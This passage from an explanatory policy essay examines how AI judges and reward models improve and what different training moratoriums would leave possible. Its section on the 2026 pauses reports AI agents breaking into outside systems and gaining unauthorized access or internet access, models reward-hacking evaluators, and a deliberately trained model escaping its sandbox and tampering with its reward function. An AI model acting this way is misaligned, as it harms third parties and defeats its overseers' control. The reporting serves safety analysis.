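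The same study found that judges often misjudge problems they can solve, with rates ranging from 14.9% to 35.2% of those problems across the models tested. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5 7B solved this problem correctly, but as a judge it praised an answer of 4 and criticized the correct one.

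Sun and colleagues trained this model to solve each problem before judging, with half the reward for a good solution and half for the right verdict. The table shows the effect of each part.

| Reward during training | Solvable problems misjudged | Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.3% | 56.7 |
| Solution only | 44.5% | 53.4 |
| Verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5 |
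| Both | 21.1% | 65.5 |

The final score is about the same as the 65.7 that Whitehouse and colleagues report for the untrained Llama 3.3 70B, though the prompts and question samples differed. Training on 20,000 examples thus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge roughly as much as one might expect from using a base model ten times larger. Before training, the model's judgments were close to guesses even on problems it could solve, so it had a lot of unused ability.

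That ability was easier to recover in mathematics than in science. The judge's error rate on solvable problems fell from 33.7% to 12.1% in mathematics, but only from 44.5% to 32.5% on graduate-level science questions. The science questions are multiple choice, so some of the "solved" ones were probably lucky guesses, with no underlying knowledge for training to recover.

Training of this kind would eventually stop helping if a judge could assess only what it can solve. Suppose a judge solves a share s of the problems, judges all of those correctly and guesses on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, which is 70% if it solves 40% of the problems and 80% if it solves 60%. A judge that reliably scored higher than this would be assessing some work it could not do itself.

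None of these studies cleanly tests whether a judge can assess work it could not do itself, because Sun and colleagues report errors only on problems the judge can solve. A better experiment would start with problems that the judge fails in all of, say, 100 attempts, then have it choose between correct and incorrect answers of similar length and style. If the judge saw one answer at a time, researchers would have to control for whether that answer was correct, as *Do Before You Judge* does, because a lenient judge looks accurate whenever most answers are right.

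Accuracy near 50% on those pairs would mean that the judge can't assess answers to a problem unless it can solve the problem itself. Researchers could then train the judge to reason and test it again, keeping only the problems it still couldn't solve. If its accuracy rose well above 50%, judges built on existing models could keep improving at assessing work beyond their own ability. If accuracy rose only with a larger base model that could solve the problems, pretraining would limit what a judge can assess.

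## What a training moratorium would stop and what would continue

Even if pretraining limits what a judge can assess, evaluators would still improve during a moratorium unless it also stopped developers from getting better performance from their existing models. Proposals differ widely on this point, and Barnett's proviso about a pause could refer to any of them.

### Three designs

A *pretraining ban* would stop new training runs above a certain size and let other work continue. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* quotes an early request for such a ban, a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause "the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Developers can't measure a model's power before training it, so later proposals mostly limit compute. Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic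 steps such as multiplying two numbers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify thresholds, with bans starting at 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The proposal with the 10²⁵ threshold, by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), sets no separate limit on post-training, so it comes close to a pure pretraining ban. How close depends on which compute counts toward the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement about whether to count pretraining compute alone or also the compute for post-training and for running the model.

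A *combined cap* limits both pretraining and post-training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The agreement would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP on models that existed before it. Many of those models are already public. According to the proposal, nobody can stop people from using them, but "it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them via ...". Monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP, which takes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week, and inspectors could see the training data. The agreement would also restrict research into better training algorithms.

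A *full halt* would end all training. The closest recent proposal came in October 2026 from more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote it, described it to Nautilus as "a temporary but durable stop on training" by the leading developers, for perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. The chips could also block any model that regulators hadn't approved.

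Holliday and his coauthors aim their plan at frontier models. A small reward model doesn't need many chips to train, so the plan would fully halt the training of reward models and AI judges only if it also covered training chips already in use.

### How much evaluator training fits under a cap

The usual estimate of training compute is six FLOP per parameter per token. Skywork trained its reward models on 26 million pairs. If we assume that each pair, including its prompt, averages 2,000 tokens, the total is 52 billion tokens. The table applies the estimate to three sizes of Llama 3.1 and compares the results with the combined cap.

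| Base model | Compute to train on 26 million pairs | Position under the combined cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Below the level where monitoring begins |
| 70 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP | Above the monitoring level, below the ban |
| 405 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | Slightly above the ban |

The smallest run would take less than two days on the 16 H100s. The largest would fit under the ban's limit if the developer dropped a quarter of the pairs, which would probably reduce accuracy only slightly because extra comparisons have diminishing returns. Training a judge to reason takes even less compute because the datasets are small. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter judge writes 16 judgments for each of the 22,000 pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues used, at 2,000 tokens per judgment including the prompt. At two FLOP per parameter per token for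 generating the judgments and six for training on them, the total is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/250 of the limit.

Even the strictest numerical limit in the comparison, 10²⁴ FLOP, would permit almost all of the evaluator training described in the research so far. It would restrict new base models. A developer could still pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion tokens, which is generous for a model that small. A 70-billion-parameter model could be trained on only about 2.4 trillion, which is not much for its size, so the cap would push developers toward small, heavily trained base models.

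A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would hardly affect evaluators of these sizes, since it would allow a training run more than 300 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's. Companies may use much bigger evaluators internally, and their teacher models are certainly bigger. Still, depending on the threshold, "a ban on larger training runs" can mean anything from a freeze on new base models to a limit that evaluator developers wouldn't notice.

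The method of counting compute could matter as much as the limit itself. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applied to a model's lifetime compute, nobody could fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, because it had passed that total before the agreement began. A separate allowance for post-training avoids this.

### What each design would leave available

In the table, the combined cap is the one *An International Agreement* describes, and the full halt, read strictly, bans any change to a model's weights.

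| Lever | Pretraining ban | Combined cap | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bases | Only existing ones, or new ones under the threshold | Same, with less fine-tuning of the largest | Existing ones, through prompting only |
| New human comparisons | Continue | Continue | Continue, but only as examples in a prompt |
| Judge fine-tuning | Continues | Continues up to 10²³ FLOP | Stops |
| Distillation from existing models | Continues | Continues up to 10²³ FLOP | Stops |
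| Inference budget | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Rubrics and tools | Continue | Continue | Continue, with no specially trained rubric writers |
| More efficient training under the cap | Continues | Small runs continue, but research on algorithms faces limits | Stops |

After a pretraining ban, developers could still build reward models and judges on larger existing base models. Skywork trained nothing above 8 billion parameters on its 26 million curated pairs, though much larger open models were available. It could be some time before the lack of new base models began to matter. How long is hard to say, because the companies that own the strongest closed models may already use them as judges.

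A full halt to training would still leave ways to improve AI judges. Human-checked examples in the prompt made Skywork's judges much more accurate, and longer reasoning did the same for o3-mini, both without changing the judge's weights. Judges could also still use search engines and code execution to get facts they lack.

But those gains come from a few methods, and each has a limit. Searching for similar examples stops helping once the prompt contains the useful ones, and extra votes soon add little. Under a full halt, a judge also couldn't be trained to use extra computation better, and that training produced most of DeepSeek-GRM's benefit from voting.

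### How much pretraining a cheap method can replace

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put post-training and pretraining on one scale. They included methods that change no weights, such as better prompts. For each method, they asked how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without it. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the method as one trained with C′ does without it, then

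compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the method improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Most of the surveyed methods scored above 5, and some scored above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

In one example, an evaluator called a verifier scored 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and submitted the one it rated highest. This improved results on that benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Training the verifier took about 0.05% as much compute as training the model, but answering a question then took 200 times as much compute as before. Training a small model on a larger one's explanations gave the same improvement as about 10 times the training compute, and took about 2.5% as much compute as the original training. InstructGPT's gain in following instructions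 was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold, but many other language benchmarks showed no gain.

Given that spread, these numbers shouldn't be read as general multipliers. A method can improve performance on its target task as much as thousands of times more compute would and do nothing for other tasks, whereas more pretraining tends to help on all of them. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their estimates are lower bounds from comparisons in other people's papers. They didn't have high confidence in any single estimate.

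Their method also gives a rough estimate of what better preference labels contribute. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model beat INF-ORM, which used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and older labels. If Meta trained both base models on about the same amount of text, the new labels improved accuracy at least as much as a ninefold increase in pretraining compute would have. This estimate applies only to static accuracy, and large teacher models helped produce the labels.

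Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI describes the tenfold figure as rough because it rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

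OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. This comparison leaves out the compute used for experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, even though a rule that counted only the final run would have recorded a decrease.

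This history suggests that both capabilities and evaluators could keep improving under a pretraining ban. But the period of gains from very little compute may be ending. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months, and it expected that pace to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon take up much of the total budget. At that point a combined cap would severely restrict frontier post-training. The 10²³ limit is about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Most of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey would fit within 3% of the original training compute, but reasoning training at the scale Epoch AI describes would not.

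It is unclear how to count training compute for distilled models. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. If regulators included it, training a small judge on a frontier model's outputs would count as a frontier-sized run, and a pretraining ban could stop it.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused parts of their training several times in 2026, mostly post-training. The trigger was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during similar tests.

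OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on August 28, after setting stricter security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments still awaited manual review.

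An environment here is a task plus the program, reward model or AI judge that scores attempts at it. Fortune (2026) notes that both companies named these environments as a source of the trouble, because a policy can learn to earn the reward in ways the developers never intended. In an example Anthropic gives from February, a model in training had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no reviewer, and was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and fixed the environments. These are failures of evaluation, and they appear in post-training because that is where evaluators' scores change a model.

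Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. It wanted to see how much harm such failures could do. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model had not misbehaved to the same degree. An evaluator's mistakes can therefore affect much more than the quality of the answers it grades. This gives developers a reason to stop post-training while continuing pretraining.

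OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* specifies that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models.

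The exception came on November 30. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic may extend the delay if the improvements aren't ready. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can check either date, and that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October in its filing for a stock market listing. The post accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic faces legal penalties for false statements in such a filing.

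None of these pauses stopped work on evaluators. OpenAI listed better reward models among the improvements it was making during the summer, and it moved safety and alignment work to its secured systems first. Anthropic reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. A pause can therefore shift people and computers to work on evaluators while policy training is suspended. These pauses were short and voluntary, though, and the companies chose what to exempt, whereas a treaty would have to put the exemption in writing.

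### Rules that limit something other than the size of a run

Most proposals from autumn 2026 do not call for a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it instead. One of his proposed laws would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic, which he heads, is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research.

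The exemption for safety research is hard to apply to AI judges. When the new model grades answers for honesty or unsafe behavior, its work looks like safety research, but when its grades on computer code make the next model a better programmer, it is doing what the waiting period is meant to prevent. Many judges do both in the same training run.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) has the same problem with a different rule. It proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, for example to 15%, and using the rest for customers, safeguards and other research. In its illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, while non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%. Evaluators could get nearly three times as much compute as before if auditors classify them as non-capabilities research, but would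 share in the cut if auditors classify them as capabilities research.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on the models themselves, with thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, together with other evaluations. Pretraining lowers perplexity directly. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore work much like a pretraining ban and leave developers free to train judges to reason. The other evaluations might detect those improvements, depending on what they measured.

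Some researchers want much more, including Lifland (2026), who argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international agreement. He believes reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower development. If evaluators stopped improving, nobody would notice over six weeks, but it would matter a great deal over many years.

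### Whether frozen policies are easier to judge

A training moratorium would slow the improvement of both evaluators and the models they evaluate, though discussions of a pause usually cover only the evaluators. An evaluator that stopped improving could still become more adequate to its job if the outputs it judges stopped getting harder to assess.

There is a good theoretical case that a training moratorium would make reward models and AI judges easier to make reliable. Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimization mainly to errors that get worse as a policy moves away from the text its reward model was trained on. If the policy's weights don't change, developers can collect labels on the kinds of answers it writes, then find and correct its evaluator's errors on them. Accuracy on a fixed test would also become a better guide to the evaluator's reliability in use, because the answers in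 a well-made test would still resemble the policy's answers a year later, whereas today a benchmark can go out of date within months.

Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 is the closest thing to a practical test. It was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and cheating and misconfigurations had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, its teams flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, rebuilt the review process and reinstated environments only after fixing them. Checking had fallen behind because the environments kept changing, and the freeze let it catch up.

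Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and that its detectors missed some flawed environments. The episode supports the fixed-target argument only by analogy, because Anthropic froze its scoring systems, not its models.

OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If so, each year without more capable models would prevent a further decline in evaluators' ability to monitor models.

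A pretraining ban could easily make an evaluator's task harder. Policies would keep changing through reinforcement learning, and developers who couldn't pretrain would probably do more of it. This would move policies further and further from their frozen base models, under pressure from the same evaluators whose reliability is in question. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under these conditions.

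Only a full halt to training would keep the policies' weights from changing, and their output could still change. Davidson and colleagues' survey includes a program that has copies of a model divide up a task, remember earlier attempts and learn from mistakes. On a coding test, the program improved performance as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, without any additional training. Someone would have to judge the longer and more complicated work that such programs produce. Developers could also still use best-of-n sampling, which can exploit an evaluator's errors.

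Gao and colleagues' own results also suggest that the benefit might be small, since their larger policy was hardly any more difficult to score than the smaller one. (Neither could try to deceive the evaluator, and current policies might.)

A moratorium would presumably end at some point. Developers would then train new models, probably using everything learned in the meantime, and evaluators adapted to the old models' mistakes would encounter unfamiliar ones all at once. Work done on evaluators during the moratorium would therefore be more useful if it had gone into general methods, such as ways to check facts and run code, than into fitting evaluators to the particular mistakes of one generation of models.

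The fixed-target argument seems strong for a full halt, weak for a combined cap and probably wrong for a pretraining ban. The designs that would do most to stop evaluators from improving would also do most to keep their task from changing.

### An illustrative forecast

This illustration assumes that without a moratorium, an AI judge's accuracy on a fixed test would rise by 4 points a year. The table also lists assumed shares of that rise that come from new base models, which a pretraining ban would remove. The last column adds the pessimistic assumption that the remaining gains halve each year as developers exhaust the existing base models.

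| Share of the gain from new bases | Points left in the first year | Total after three years, steady gains | Total after three years, halving gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 9 | 5.25 |
| One half | 2 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |

Without the ban, evaluators would gain 12 points over three years. With it, they still improve in every row, but the gain ranges from about a seventh to three quarters of that amount.

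The calculation assumes that the contributions of base models and post-training simply add up, but Wang and colleagues' results show why they may not. On general knowledge, accuracy rose 15.4 points, from 63.6 with the small model and 7,000 pairs to 79.0 with the large model and 800,000 pairs. More data alone added 4.4 points and a larger model alone added 6.6, for a total of 11.0. The other 4.4 points appeared only when both changed, because the larger model gained more from the additional data.

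The same four numbers are consistent with crediting those 4.4 points to either the larger model or the data, so the larger model's share depends on which is counted first. If the larger model comes first, it gets credit for 6.6 of the 15.4 points, or 43%. If the data comes first, the larger model adds 11.0 points, or 71%. In mathematics, the same calculation gives the larger model between 12% and 65%.

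The higher figure applies to a pretraining ban, because a ban removes both the larger model and the extra benefit that new data would have brought to it. Only the smaller model's gain from data would remain, which was 29% of the full gain on general knowledge and 35% in mathematics, between the bottom two rows of the table. Davidson and colleagues give a similar warning about their own estimates, since many post-training methods work only in sufficiently large models. But Wang and colleagues compared models that differ tenfold in size and datasets that differ in quality, so these percentages aren't a forecast for any particular year.

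Other effects would raise the totals. The table assumes no increase in post-training effort after a ban, but the pauses of 2026 suggest that staff and compute would move to post-training. If this shift raised the remaining gains by half, the first-year figure in the middle row would be 3 points instead of 2. Developers could also build evaluators on existing bases larger than the ones they now use, so the loss of new bases might not show for a year or two.

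The table also measures accuracy on a fixed test, which leaves out changes in the policies. Suppose new policies produce answers that are harder to judge, lowering an unchanged judge's accuracy by 3 points a year. Without a moratorium, a judge that improves by 4 points a year on the fixed test gains only 1 point on the answers it has to grade. If a moratorium halved that improvement but also froze the policies, the judge would gain 2 points a year. If post-training kept making the policies' answers harder to judge at the same rate, the judge would lose 1 point a year.

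Researchers could estimate how much accuracy a judge loses as the models it judges change, without waiting for a moratorium. They would have one unchanged judge compare right and wrong answers from several generations of models to the same questions with known solutions. Any drop in its accuracy from one generation to the next would be the loss that freezing the models being judged could prevent.
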